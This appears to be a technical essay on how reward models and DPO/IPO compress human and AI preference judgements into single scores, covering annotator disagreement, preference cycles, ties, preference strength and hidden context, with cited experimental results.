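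The mix of labels has this effect only because the criterion varies and the reward model's input doesn't show which one applied. If all judges gave accuracy 2 points and politeness 1 on every pair, a single score would fit exactly, and its exchange rate would match the judges' regardless of how many pairs of each kind they saw. If the criterion depended on the prompt, with judges using accuracy for medical questions and politeness for complaint letters, a network could learn a separate exchange rate for each. But a single group of judges can create the same problem as two sets of instructions if they focus on accuracy for some pairs and politeness for others, for reasons the text doesn't reveal.

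This is an inference from test theory. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) report the closest thing to a direct test on reward models. In their Anthropic dataset, half the labels record which response was more helpful and half record which was less harmful. They trained one reward model on each half and one on both. To measure harmlessness, they used jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into a harmful answer, and counted how often each model scored the harmful response above a safe one.

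| Training labels | Harmful response scores higher | Agreement with helpfulness labels |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |

The combined model falls between the other two on both measures, as the theory predicts. But three mixtures are too few to show how the exchange rate changes, and the combined model also had more data. A better test would hold the number of labels fixed and vary the share of each kind in small steps. It should also include a check for instability, because single-trait fits are less reliable when two traits correlate negatively, as helpfulness and harmlessness may in answers to dangerous requests.

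An experiment could test whether the blend of qualities in a reward model's score changes as it did in the reading test. If a developer's early comparisons involve weak models, the responses may differ mainly in accuracy, while later comparisons between strong models may depend mostly on style. A reward model fitted to both could then follow accuracy at the low end of its scale and style at the high end, where most responses from the policy being trained score.

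### Opposed groups and indifferent ones

People can differ in the same way as instructions. Suppose half the annotators prefer response A to response B with log-odds of +4, and the other half prefer B just as strongly. Each group picks its favorite 98% of the time, but A wins half of the pooled comparisons. The fitted scores are therefore equal, as they would be if every annotator were indifferent. If the reference policy gives A and B equally often, so does the trained policy. That is fine for indifferent users, but in the divided population, half of these responses go to someone who would almost always choose the other one.

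Pooling also understates strong preferences. If half the annotators prefer A with log-odds of 4 and half prefer B with log-odds of 0.5, their average log-odds are 1.75 in A's favor. But the pooled probability of preferring A is 68%, which corresponds to log-odds of only 0.75. *The Sign Estimator* argues that standard preference learning can give weak preferences too much influence and strong ones too little, and proposes a different way to combine the labels.

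Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026) prove in *What Does Disagreement Mean?* that no test based on anonymous, forced choices can determine whether a 50–50 split comes from noise, a lasting division between people, or ties that the interface didn't let anyone record. The remedy for noise is more careful labeling, the remedy for a lasting division is personalization, and the remedy for ties is asking for more information. Two changes to data collection make it possible to distinguish the three cases.

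| Source of the 50–50 split | One annotator's two answers differ | Annotators who would mark a tie |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone's choice varies at random | 50% | 0% |
| Two groups with log-odds of +4 and −4 | 3.5% | 0% |
| Nobody has a preference | 50% | 100% |

To measure lasting division, an analyst takes the rate at which two annotators disagree and subtracts the rate at which one annotator, asked twice, gives different answers. In the divided population, that is 50% minus 3.5%, or 46.5 percentage points. If p is a person's probability of choosing A, the difference equals half the variance of 2p − 1 across people. The method assumes a person's preferences stay fixed between the two answers, so it can miss a mixture of rankings within one person. Saravanan and colleagues tested it only on simulated data that met their assumptions.

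### Hidden context and distributional scores

Siththaranjan and colleagues treat momentary errors and differences in people and instructions as one problem. They define hidden context as anything that affects a judgment but is not an input to the reward model. In their main example, a company trains a college-admissions chatbot on its customers' preferences. Most customers have high incomes and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students pay for college. Training therefore makes the chatbot mention the grants less often, which greatly harms the few who need them.

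Suppose that mentioning the grants gives 80% of users a loss of 1 unit of benefit and the other 20% a gain of 20 units. The average effect is a gain of 3.2 units, yet 80% of comparisons go against mentioning them. If the 20% gained only 2 units, the average effect would be a loss of 0.4 units, but everyone would still make the same choices. An algorithm given only the choices can't distinguish these cases. Siththaranjan and colleagues use this kind of ambiguity to prove that no method can always recover the order of average benefits from such comparisons. The standard fit recovers the Borda order, which matches the order of average benefits if hidden context adds the same kind of independent noise to every response. The two orders can differ when a few people have much more at stake than the rest.

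The proof assumes that a choice shows only which response a person prefers. In reality, people make more mistakes when they care less, so error rates contain some information about how strongly people prefer a response. But *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) also concludes that anonymous comparisons are not enough to learn the average reward across different types of user.

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose giving each response a distribution of scores instead of a single number. In one version, every response has a mean μ and a spread s, and

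P(A preferred to B) = Φ((μ(A) − μ(B)) / √(s(A)² + s(B)²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal curve. This is Thurstone's law with a separate spread for each response and no correlations. It also has the form of Halff's formula, with the square root as the distance, so it can represent large differences in consistency but never a preference cycle. The other version gives each response a set of probabilities over a grid of possible scores. That makes responses resemble the independent lotteries X, Y and Z, and they can form a cycle in the same way.

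A 50–50 split on one pair gives no information about the spread, so the model has to infer it from comparisons with other responses. Of two responses with the same mean, the more divisive one will lose more often to a poor response and win more often against an excellent one.

In the experiment on Anthropic's data, the models had no information about which labels concerned helpfulness and which concerned harmlessness. The researchers calculated the share of the variation in scores that differences between the means could explain. This share was lower when the labels followed two criteria. For the mean-and-spread version, it was 0.89 on the helpfulness labels, 0.77 on the harmlessness labels and 0.53 on the two combined. For the version with a grid of scores, the shares were 0.63, 0.53 and 0.41. The measure is therefore useful for comparing datasets under one model. No fixed threshold would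 identify mixed labels in both versions, because 0.53 came from mixed labels in one and from harmlessness labels alone in the other.

The distributions also make it possible to rank responses cautiously, by a low percentile of their scores. In the grid version, ranking by the first percentile instead of the mean reduced the share of jailbreaks in which the harmful response ranked higher from 32.1% to 13.4%, while accuracy on helpfulness stayed at 66.2%. In the mean-and-spread version, the share fell from 30.5% to 20.3%, and accuracy on helpfulness fell from 68.4% to 66.4%. When ranking by the mean, both versions did worse on jailbreaks than the ordinary reward model, which ranked the harmful response higher in 25.1% of them.

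Ranking responses by a low percentile penalizes any divisive response, whatever the reason for the division. It penalizes a harmful answer that follows instructions well, but it would also make the chatbot even less likely to mention Pell Grants, because that information is divisive too.

### Why a third option helps

Annotators' types can be impossible to recover even with unlimited data. *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* (Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis, 2024) shows this for rewards that are weighted sums of known features, when each annotator makes one choice between two responses. If half the annotators have one set of weights and the other half have the opposite weights, every pooled comparison comes out at 50%, whether their preferences are weak or strong.

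Asking people to choose among three responses distinguishes a divided population from an indifferent one. Suppose the divided population above also considers a compromise, C. One group gives A, C and B scores of 2, 0 and −2, and the other gives them −2, 0 and 2. All three pairwise comparisons are still 50–50. But when people choose the best of all three, the standard extension of Bradley–Terry predicts that 44% will choose A, 44% B and only 12% C. Indifferent people would choose each a third of the time.

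Chidambaram and colleagues take the general result from econometrics. With enough people, one choice each among three or more options determines the whole distribution of weights. Each person only has to pick a favorite, not rank all the options. The result requires that the responses vary widely in their features, that which responses people see does not depend on their preferences, and that the distribution of weights does not have extremely heavy tails.

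In this linear model, if two responses differ by a small amount x in one feature, the chance of choosing the one with more of it is about 1/2 + wx/4, where w is the average weight people give that feature. Comparisons of nearly identical responses can therefore reveal average weights, but not how widely people differ around them. This depends on the same weights applying to small and large differences, an assumption that is not built into a neural reward model.

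Many binary choices from each known annotator would also work, but those choices must cover at least as many independent directions as the reward has features. For a large language model, this could require thousands of comparisons per person.

### Habits that become part of the score

Disagreement is not the only source of weak pooled preferences. Judges may also miss a difference that would matter to them if they noticed it. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, writes the log-odds of a choice as

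η + β × Δ.

Here Δ is the difference in reward the judge would see after careful thought, β is the attention the judge gives it, and η is a default preference, such as for confident answers or for the response on the left. A 50–50 split can then mean the two responses are equally good, or that one is much better in a way that is hard to see.

Suppose a careful judge would score a hesitant but correct answer 1 point above a confident but wrong one. If β is 0.5 and confidence adds 0.8 to the log-odds, the log-odds favor the wrong answer by 0.3. If every confident response gets the same bonus and attention is constant, the log-odds still sum to zero around every loop, so none of the tests for a single scale would detect the habit of favoring confidence.

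Uneven attention can reverse a ranking without any default. In Xing's example, A, B and C have true rewards of 2, 1 and 0. Judges readily notice C's flaw when they compare it with B but can easily miss it when they compare it with A. They choose A over B 60% of the time, A over C 60% of the time, and B over C 88% of the time. The majority chooses the option with the higher true reward in every pair, but B's average win rate is 64% and A's is 60%, so the Bradley–Terry fit ranks B first when all pairs are sampled equally.

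More labels of the same kind do not solve this. Xing shows that for any rewards and attention levels, some set of defaults reproduces the observed probabilities exactly. Even with no defaults, the data determine only the product of β and Δ. If the level of attention is known, halving it roughly quadruples the minimum number of labels needed to tell which of two similar responses is better.

Xing looked for these effects in an experiment in which 25 people made 31,854 judgments about which of two tilted bars was closer to a target angle. The effect of a given difference on people's choices varied sixfold between people. Each extra second looking at one bar was associated with a 0.91 increase in the log-odds of choosing it, though people may also look longer at a bar they are already leaning toward. Average response times fell from 2.2 seconds when the bars were equally close to 1.4 seconds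 when the difference was largest. A single choice gave almost no information about the size of the difference, while the response time gave a little. But Xing has no comparable data from annotators of language models. Votes from Arena do contain a cyclic component too large for sampling noise to explain (p = 0.008). Since the votes combine many prompts and voters, disagreement could have produced it as easily as inattention.

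### Repairs and the data they require

The main alternatives to a single score need different information from annotators, and all of them leave a decision to the developer.

| Repair | Extra data | What the developer must still supply |
|---|---|---|
| A separate score for each quality | Labels or ratings for each quality | A list of qualities, chosen in advance, and their weights |
| A distribution of scores for each response | No new kind of label, but enough overlap between comparisons to estimate spread | A rule for divisive responses |
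| A separate model for each annotator or type | Annotator identities with many labels each, or choices among three or more responses | A way to match users to models, or to combine the models |

Separate scores make the exchange rate an explicit choice. Leucht and Miller (1992) took a similar approach to test development in *Unidimensional calibrations and interpretations of composite traits for multidimensional tests*. They grouped items by the blend of traits each item measured best and fitted a single-trait model to each group. On simulated data, this made the estimates more robust and the scores easier to interpret, with almost no loss of fit. For language models, Chidambaram and colleagues object that ratings on several qualities cost more than binary choices, and that developers may not foresee which cultural or political differences will matter. Separate scores also don't remove annotators'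 habits. If confident answers seem more accurate to annotators, the accuracy score will also reward confidence.

Chidambaram and colleagues adapted direct preference optimization (DPO) to handle different types of annotators. Their method estimates how likely each annotator is to belong to each type, trains one model per type with the labels weighted by those probabilities, and repeats the two steps. They tested it on simulated users with three personalities, two of them exact opposites, who each made one choice. With three options per choice, the models predicted the opposed types' preferences correctly 58% of the time. With two options, their accuracy was 52% and 55%, compared with 53% and 51% for a single model trained on everyone. Models trained with the true types known and much more data reached 76% and 77%, so the third option helped but left most of the gap. For the third personality,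 the single model was more accurate than the three-option method, at 67% against 63%.

The results were also mixed for simulated users, who were based on survey data from four countries and answered 32 poll questions each. Separate models were about 3 percentage points more accurate than a single model for Britain and about 1 point more accurate for Pakistan, but about 2 points less accurate for Indonesia and about 1 point less accurate for Mexico.

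*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* finds that even minimal information about annotators can noticeably improve training. It also finds that feedback from every type of user on each comparison is enough to learn the single policy that maximizes average reward.

A developer who can't identify a user's type has to serve everyone with one policy. Chidambaram and colleagues build that policy by combining the inferred groups' models to minimize the largest loss any group suffers relative to its own model. The largest loss was 1.73 on the poll data, compared with 3.18 for the single model, and 3.44 on the personality data, compared with 4.14. They measured these losses with the implicit rewards of the groups' own models, so the figures depend on how well the method inferred the groups.

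## Measuring the loss in language-model preference data

The earlier examples show what a scalar fit can lose, but not how much it loses in practice. In language-model data, researchers have mostly measured one kind of loss, preference cycles. They have mostly studied these cycles in AI judges, which can compare every pair of responses cheaply, and there is much less evidence about human judges.

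### Cycles in AI judgments

In *Voting with the Graph*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested language models as judges on RewardBench 2, a public test set for reward models, using four responses to each prompt. The judge compared all six pairs of responses. Each clear preference became an arrow from the winner to the loser, and ties added none. The conflict rate is the share of prompts whose arrows contain a cycle. The current version of the paper reports conflict rates of 5.0% for GPT-5.2 and 8.2% for DeepSeek-V3.2. An earlier version, titled *Taming the Judge*, reported an average of 4.9% and a maximum of 6.7%. RewardBench 2 is not training data, but developers also train on pairwise AI judgments, and the paper names Kimi K2 and Nemotron 3 as examples.

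These rates are far below the 62.5% expected from a judge that picks at random. Six comparisons among four responses can come out in 64 ways, and 40 of these contain a cycle. The rates would be lower if they were counted per triple instead of per set of four. Without ties, a set of four that contains a cycle has one or two circular triples out of four, so a 5% conflict rate means that 1.25% to 2.5% of triples are circular.

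The conflict rate depends on how often the judge declares a tie, and a judge that called every pair a tie would have a rate of zero. One judge, Qwen3-32B, had conflict rates from 2.3% to 6.7% when only its instructions changed. The instructions with the lowest conflict rate also gave the lowest accuracy, 76.8%, compared with 85.7% for the instructions with the highest conflict rate. *Voting with the Graph* attributes this to cautious instructions, which produce more ties and so leave fewer arrows to form cycles.

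Xu, Ruis and colleagues counted circular triples directly in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025). They took responses from three language models at a time and had an LLM judge compare each pair in both orders. With GPT-4-Turbo as the judge, 4.0% of triples were non-transitive when the three models differed clearly in quality, and 8.5% when they were closely matched. With the weaker GPT-3.5-Turbo, the rate was 21% to 23% regardless of the quality gap, close to the 25% that coin flips would produce.

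Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury (2026), in *LFQA-HP-1M*, found violation rates of 4.7% for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama-4-Scout and 15.3% for Gemini-2.5-flash on long answers to questions. They treat a triple as untestable if one response wins both of its first two comparisons, because the third comparison then can't complete a cycle. This suggests that their rates exclude such triples. If so, the rates would be about two thirds as large when calculated over all triples.

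| Judge | What the rate counts | Rate | Rate for coin flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | Sets of four with a cycle | 5.0% | 62.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Sets of four with a cycle | 8.2% | 62.5% |
| GPT-4-Turbo | Triples | 4.0–8.5% | 25% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | Triples | 20.9–22.9% | 25% |
| GPT-4o | Testable triples | 4.7% | 33% |
| Llama-4-Scout | Testable triples | 12.2% | 33% |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | Testable triples | 15.3% | 33% |

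Ordinary mistakes could explain most of these figures. If a judge has a fixed ranking and errs independently on a fraction e of answers, a fraction e(1−e) of triples will be circular, so an error rate of about 9% would produce the 8.5% rate. Errors are also more likely on close pairs, where Xu and colleagues found more cycles. But the cycle rate alone can't rule out other causes. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) attributes cycles in a model's repeated choices to a mixture of several consistent orderings, which can also produce cycles in a person's choices.

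Some researchers have tried to determine whether cycles are noise by deleting them and seeing whether training improves. *Voting with the Graph* removes the judgments that conflict with an approximate best overall ranking before computing rewards. A Qwen3-14B model trained this way scored 52.9% on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult prompts, against 51.6% for one trained on simple win rates and 52.5% for one trained on scores from the Hodge decomposition. The standard deviation between runs was about one point. *Towards Acyclic Preference Evaluation of Language Models via Multiple Evaluators* (2024) also reports gains from removing cycles and concludes that most cycles are noise. The gains don't establish this, because all these methods reduce the judgments to one number or rank per response, which can't represent a cycle. Removing cycles could therefore help even if they reflected real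 preferences.

Averaging preferences over prompts hides most cycles. Xu and colleagues found no cycles among 20 language models when they compared them using GPT-4-Turbo's average preferences, balanced across both presentation orders.

### The missing human rates

Published figures for how often people's preferences form cycles when they compare model responses are hard to find and may not exist. Few datasets could be used to calculate such a rate. As *Towards Acyclic Preference Evaluation* notes, OpenAI built its 2022 training data from rankings, and a ranking can't record a cycle in a single labeler's preferences.

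A large dataset doesn't help detect cycles if its labels come from an ordering. Jahan and colleagues' dataset has 1.3 million human preferences, but they report violation rates only for the AI judges. About 95% of the human labels come from Reddit and Stack Exchange, where one answer counts as preferred to another if it appeared later and still has a higher score. Scores put the answers in order, so these labels can't form a cycle even if the voters' preferences do.

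The cyclic datasets in papers on new preference models do not fill the gap either. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024) and *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) both build cycles from UltraFeedback, a collection of AI ratings on qualities such as honesty and helpfulness, by comparing each pair of responses on a different quality. Response A might beat B on honesty, B beat C on helpfulness, and C beat A on truthfulness. This is a fair way to test whether a model can learn a cycle, but it does not measure how often judges produce one.

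The closest human figure is probably the 4% average for people comparing short written statements of motives. Rates for AI judges are a poor substitute because they measure only one judge's inconsistency, while human preference data also contain disagreement between people.

### Why theory predicts cycles almost everywhere

Disagreement between people can create majority cycles even if every person has a consistent ranking. Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, prove that such cycles become almost certain as the number of responses grows, even with only three labelers. They require only that a reward model score the majority's choice higher in every pair. Without ties, such scores exist if and only if there is no majority cycle.

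In the simplest version of the theorem, each labeler ranks all n responses uniformly at random. The probability of a majority cycle is then at least 1 − c₁e^(−c₂n), where c₁ and c₂ are positive constants.

Three random rankings of three responses produce a majority cycle in 12 of 216 cases, or 5.6%. If the n responses are divided into separate groups of three, the rankings within different groups are independent, so the chance that no group contains a cycle is 17/18 raised to the number of groups. The chance that at least one group contains a cycle is therefore 44% with 30 responses and 99.7% with 300. The chance of a cycle anywhere among the responses is higher still, because triples drawn from different groups can also form cycles.

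The share of circular triples, however, stays at 5.6% on average no matter how many responses there are, so a cycle somewhere can be nearly certain even though few triples are circular. A measurement on four responses falls near the start of this curve, where three labelers ranking at random would produce a majority cycle between 11% and 22% of the time.

If every ranking is equally likely, no response is better than any other. Liu, Long and colleagues relax this assumption with the Luce model, which gives each response i a positive weight λ(i). A labeler picks a first choice with probability proportional to the weights, then picks a second from the remaining responses in the same way, and so on. The theorem still holds if all the weights lie between two fixed positive limits, but its constants then depend on those limits and on the number of labelers.

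Differences in quality make cycles much rarer. For three labelers and three responses with weights a, b and c, the probability of a majority cycle is

12(abc)² / [(a+b+c)³ (a+b)(b+c)(c+a)].

With equal weights, the probability is 5.6%. It falls to 0.8% if each response beats the next one down 75% of the time, and to about 0.01% if the rate is 90%. The theorem still holds because the weights have fixed limits, so as the number of responses grows, many of them must be nearly equal in quality. A policy that produces hundreds of similar answers might meet this condition, but a dataset that pairs one strong answer with a few weak ones does not.

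A more basic problem with reading the theorem as a measure of what a reward model loses is that the cycles arise because only a few people vote. Under the Luce model, a labeler ranks i above j with probability λ(i) / (λ(i) + λ(j)), which is exactly the Bradley–Terry formula, so scores equal to the logarithms of the weights would reproduce the whole population's preference matrix without error. With a fixed set of responses of unequal weight, the majorities settle into the order of the weights as more people vote. The cycles would matter if the three labelers were the only people whose preferences counted, but usually they stand in for a much larger group.

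Real populations may not follow the Luce model, and a population split equally among the three rankings behind the earlier two-thirds cycle would produce a majority cycle no matter how many people voted. Liu, Long and colleagues also sampled possible divisions of a population among the six rankings of three responses, and about 6% of those divisions produced a majority cycle. That figure assumes that all divisions are equally likely, which is no more realistic than assuming that all rankings are equally likely. The only way to find out how often groups of people form cycles over model responses is to measure it directly.

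### Labels without a stable preference

Some of the structure in preference data may not be worth keeping. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that annotators often answer without having a preference, or construct one on the spot from whatever the question brings to mind. They examined the PRISM dataset, where people rated chatbot responses, and the PluriHarms dataset, where people rated how harmful a prompt was. They called a person's ratings inconsistent if the person scored two very similar items at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale.

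In PluriHarms, 36% of similar pairs were inconsistent. The figure for PRISM is uncertain because the main results give 20% (136 of 683 pairs), while an appendix gives 55% (24,138 of 43,933) at the same similarity threshold.

In the 44 clearest cases, someone rated an identical exchange twice and gave scores at least 15 points apart. One person rated a chatbot's reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. The researchers judged that 57% of the 44 cases reflected no real preference, 32% a preference constructed at the time, and 9% a mistake such as not reading the response. These percentages describe only cases already known to be inconsistent, so the 57% figure can't be applied to all labels. They also depend on the researchers' view of whether anyone could plausibly care about the content.

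Ghafouri and colleagues also report that removing inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful for 18.6% of PluriHarms prompts. Consistent raters gave harm scores 13 points higher on average, so the errors did not cancel out. In a simulation with five raters per prompt, the verdict changed for 17 prompts when all five came from the consistent half and for 11 when all five came from the inconsistent half. It is unclear how these counts relate to the 18.6%.

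The filter compares the spread of a person's ratings within a theme, such as privacy, with the spread expected from a random selection of their ratings. Someone who carefully separates mild privacy problems from serious ones will have a wide spread within the theme and can therefore look inconsistent. So the flipped verdicts show that the choice of raters matters, but not that the remaining raters were right. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether such filtering would improve a reward model.

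Both datasets record ratings of single items, and comparisons may be more consistent than ratings. A person who uses the scale differently from day to day could rate the same reply 50 one day and 80 the next, yet always prefer it to the same alternative.

Random labels in a set of comparisons can make the Bradley–Terry model appear to fail. Suppose the model holds exactly, with A beating B 90% of the time and B beating C 90% of the time, so that A beats C 98.8% of the time. Now replace a fifth of the labels with coin flips. The three probabilities become 82%, 82% and 89%, and the log-odds around the loop from A to B to C and back to A sum to 0.94 instead of zero. With a large enough sample, a test would reject a single scale, and a pairwise preference model would fit the labels better, but only because it captured the effect of careless answers.

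### Strength of preference and ties

Binary labels don't record how strong a preference is, which may be more useful to know than whether preferences form cycles. In the example of two translations that differ by one typing error, 95% of readers prefer the clean copy, so a Bradley–Terry fit to that pair implies a large gap in quality. If readers could say that their preference was slight, the developer would learn that the gap is small but easy to see.

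Wang and colleagues tested the value of such information in *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024). Earlier work had compared reward models trained on comparisons with models trained to predict ratings, but on different data. Wang and colleagues collected both kinds of label for the same responses, including how strongly people preferred one response to the other. They ended up combining the two approaches in their best model. They also introduced the scaled Bradley–Terry loss, which multiplies the loss on each comparison by the strength of the preference:

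loss = −m log σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected)).

Scaling the loss by preference strength makes a preference of strength 3 count like three preferences of strength 1. Llama 2's loss instead subtracts a margin m from the score gap inside the sigmoid σ. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, scaling worked better than the margin.

Scaling can change which response wins. Suppose 55 people slightly prefer A, with strength 1, and 45 strongly prefer B, with strength 3. The ordinary fit puts A ahead by 0.20. In the scaled fit, A gets 55 points and B gets 135, which puts B ahead by 0.90. Scaling could protect a minority with a lot at stake, such as the students who need to hear about Pell Grants. It also gives more influence to people who call every preference strong, much as Bradley's tasters differed in how much of the scale they used.

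Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences*, try to avoid this problem by asking which of two preferences is stronger. If the preference for A over B is stronger than the preference for C over D, then r(A) − r(B) should exceed r(C) − r(D). Their loss uses the model's current score gap for the weaker preference as the margin for the stronger one. The two preferences can come from different prompts, because score gaps don't depend on the arbitrary level of each prompt's scores.

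They tested the idea by training Llama-3.2-3B with a version of DPO and measuring how often a separate reward model rated its responses above those from ordinary DPO.

| Source of strength information | Win rate, strength from AI scores | Win rate, 5,000 preferences and strength comparisons by GPT-4.1-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Same margin for every comparison | 54.9% | 53.1% |
| Score difference as the margin | 61.3% | 56.9% |
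| Score difference as a weight (scaled loss) | 53.7% | 50.7% |
| Comparisons of preference strength | 62.4% | 62.2% |

Comparing strengths clearly helped in the smaller experiment, but in the larger one its lead over score margins was within the margin of error. The scaled loss did worse than score margins here, the reverse of the earlier result, so the best way to use strength seems to depend on the training method. None of the strength information came from people, and annotators have yet to be shown to make these comparisons reliably.

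Ties raise a similar problem. Suppose 30% of judges prefer A, 10% prefer B and 60% see no difference. Dropping the ties leaves A with 75% of the labels and a lead of 1.10. Splitting them evenly gives A 60% and a lead of 0.41. Splitting better predicts how the judges would vote if they all had to choose, but both methods lose the fact that most judges saw no difference.

Ties also complicate cycle rates. *Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026) cites a finding that ties account for 85% to 90% of transitivity violations in AI judgments. For example, a judge might call A and B equal and B and C equal, yet prefer A to C. This violates transitivity, but we would expect it if small differences in quality were hard to notice.

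### A checklist for one's own data

A developer can estimate most of these losses with a modest amount of extra annotation.

1. Count the closed triples in which someone judged all three pairs directly. Leave out pairs derived from rankings, ratings or vote totals. If few triples remain, collect a small set.
2. Record ties and strength of preference, even if the current loss ignores them. Refit the reward model with ties split evenly, and again with strengths as weights, and count how many pairs of responses change order.
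3. Repeat some items for the same annotator. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating 5% to 8% of items, with at least 20 others in between and 15 to 20 repeats per person. In their example, a 5% repeat rate adds $250 to a $5,000 budget.
4. Report cycles per triple, next to the rate for coin flips and with ties counted separately. For an AI judge, show both orders and run the judge several times, since *Can LLMs Rank?* (2026) treats consistency within a run and variation between runs as separate properties. Break the rate down by prompt, as *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability* (2026) does by document, because an average can hide a few prompts with many cycles.
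5. Compare the scalar reward model with a pairwise preference model on held-out data.

The last step is to train both models from the same language model on the same comparisons, then calculate the average of −log(probability assigned to the judge's actual choice) on prompts that neither model has seen. If the pairwise model has a lower average, it has learned something about the choices that the scalar model missed.

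The difference will usually look small. With equal sampling, a scalar model loses 0.070 per comparison on the 55/40/5 example and 0.057 on a cycle in which each response beats the next two thirds of the time. If one triple in twenty formed such a cycle and the rest fitted a single scale, the average difference would be about 0.003. The developer would need roughly 2,700 independent held-out comparisons for a difference of that size to reach two standard errors.

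A pairwise model may also do better because it processes both responses together and detects details that a scalar model misses. To separate this advantage from the loss from using a single score, the developer can take several responses to each held-out prompt and use the pairwise model to predict the preference in every pair, averaging over both orders. The developer can then fit Bradley–Terry scores to those predictions and test both the original and the fitted probabilities on the judges' actual choices. If the fitted probabilities do worse, the single score is responsible, because everything else is the same.

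Interpreting the result still requires the repeat data from step 3, since random answers can also favor the pairwise model. Better prediction of labels also doesn't guarantee a better policy. In the larger experiment by Chittepu and colleagues, one way of selecting strength comparisons raised accuracy on held-out preferences from 71% to 80%, but the resulting model's win rate was 57.8%, compared with 62.4% for a version with 71% accuracy.

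## What DPO keeps and loses by skipping the reward model

Direct preference optimization (DPO) has no separate reward model, but it still reduces each response to one number. It fits a Bradley–Terry model whose scores are computed from the policy's probabilities.

### How the reward model drops out

Two-stage training fits a reward model first, then looks for the policy with the highest average score minus β times its KL divergence from the reference policy. For a single prompt, write ref(y) for the reference policy's probability of response y, and let π* be the policy proportional to ref(y) × e^(r(y)/β). If Z is the sum of these products over all responses, taking logarithms gives

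r(y) = β log(π*(y)/ref(y)) + β log Z.

Substituting this into the objective shows that any policy π achieves a value of

β log Z − β × KL(π, π*).

The first term doesn't depend on π, and the KL divergence is zero only when π equals π*, so π* is the best policy.

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, used the same equation in the other direction. Any policy π is the best policy for some set of scores, and those scores are β log(π(y)/ref(y)) plus a constant. This expression without the constant is the implicit reward. Nobody can compute Z for a language model, because it sums over every possible response, but it is the same for all responses to a prompt and cancels when one score is subtracted from another. Putting the implicit reward into the Bradley–Terry loss gives the DPO loss:

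loss = −log σ(β log[π(chosen)/ref(chosen)] − β log[π(rejected)/ref(rejected)]).

Rafailov and colleagues also prove that this substitution can represent any set of scores up to a constant for each prompt. Subtracting β log Z from the score of each response to a prompt gives the implicit reward of a valid policy and leaves the differences between scores unchanged. The proof assumes that the policy can assign any probabilities to the responses and that the reference policy gives every response a nonzero probability.

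Under those conditions, DPO minimizes the same loss over the same score differences as a reward model. With unlimited data, it therefore reaches the same projection and produces the same policy as two-stage training. In the example of 100 people whose rankings split 55/40/5, DPO favors B over A as strongly as two-stage training does, even though 55 people prefer A. *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (2026) notes that, under the Bradley–Terry model, a response that wins more than half of its comparisons with another must have the higher true reward. The preferences in this example don't fit that model, so DPO's implicit reward can break this rule.

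DPO also handles cycles no better than a separate reward model does. *Mind the Gap* (2026) notes that no scalar reward can fully capture cyclic preferences, and DPO's implicit reward is a scalar. In the earlier two-thirds cycle, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, equal sampling gives all three the same implicit reward, so the trained policy is the same as the reference policy.

In practice, the pairs often come from the reference policy, and the cycle can then shift the trained policy away from the reference. Suppose the reference policy gives A half the time, and B and C a quarter of the time each. Pairs that include A are the most common, which favors C because C beats A. C's implicit reward is 0.17 higher than A's, and B's is 0.17 lower than A's. With β = 0.1, training raises C's share from 25% to 71% and cuts B's to about 2%.

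In experiments with models of up to 6 billion parameters, Rafailov and colleagues found that DPO matched or beat reinforcement learning at controlling sentiment, summarizing and answering single prompts, and was much simpler to run. But a developer can reuse one reward model with several values of β, whereas DPO needs a new training run for each. Two-stage training also lets the policy generate new responses for the reward model to score, while standard DPO learns only from the responses in its dataset.

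Newer methods described as reward-free often keep the implicit reward. *Proximal Preference Optimization* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) limits how far each update can change response probabilities, so a developer can train on the same data repeatedly without the policy drifting too far. This addresses a weakness of DPO, but the method still gives each response one implicit reward.

### IPO replaces the score with a win rate

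Identity preference optimization (IPO), which Azar and colleagues proposed in 2023, doesn't assume the Bradley–Terry model. Calandriello, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation*, describe its goal as maximizing the probability that the policy's response beats one from a fixed source μ, minus β times the KL divergence from the reference policy. The best policy is proportional to

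ref(y) × e^(w(y)/β),

where w(y) is the average probability that y beats a response drawn from μ. This has the same form as before, with a win rate in place of the Bradley–Terry score. *Explicit Preference Optimization* (2025) accordingly writes IPO as ordinary reward maximization with w(y) as the reward.

IPO can learn this policy directly from comparisons. Let h be the log of π(A)/ref(A) minus the log of π(B)/ref(B). For each comparison between A and B, the loss is (h − 1/(2β))² if A wins and (h + 1/(2β))² if B wins. If A wins with probability p, the average loss is smallest at

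h = (p − 1/2)/β.

IPO therefore fits the win probabilities by least squares, using differences between response scores. When the pairs come independently from μ, the fit gives each response its average win rate, up to a constant. Any cyclic part of the win probabilities is left as error, much as in the Hodge decomposition of the log-odds.

For the 55/40/5 example, let μ be uniform and count a response compared with itself as half a win. The average win rates are 0.53 for A, 0.63 for B and 0.33 for C, so B ranks first again. With β = 0.1 and a uniform reference policy, IPO's policy produces B about 71% of the time, A 26% and C 4%. IPO and DPO differ in how far apart they place the responses, but they always agree on the order if their pairs come from the same source and the policy is unrestricted, because the Bradley–Terry fit also ranks responses by their average win rate against that source.

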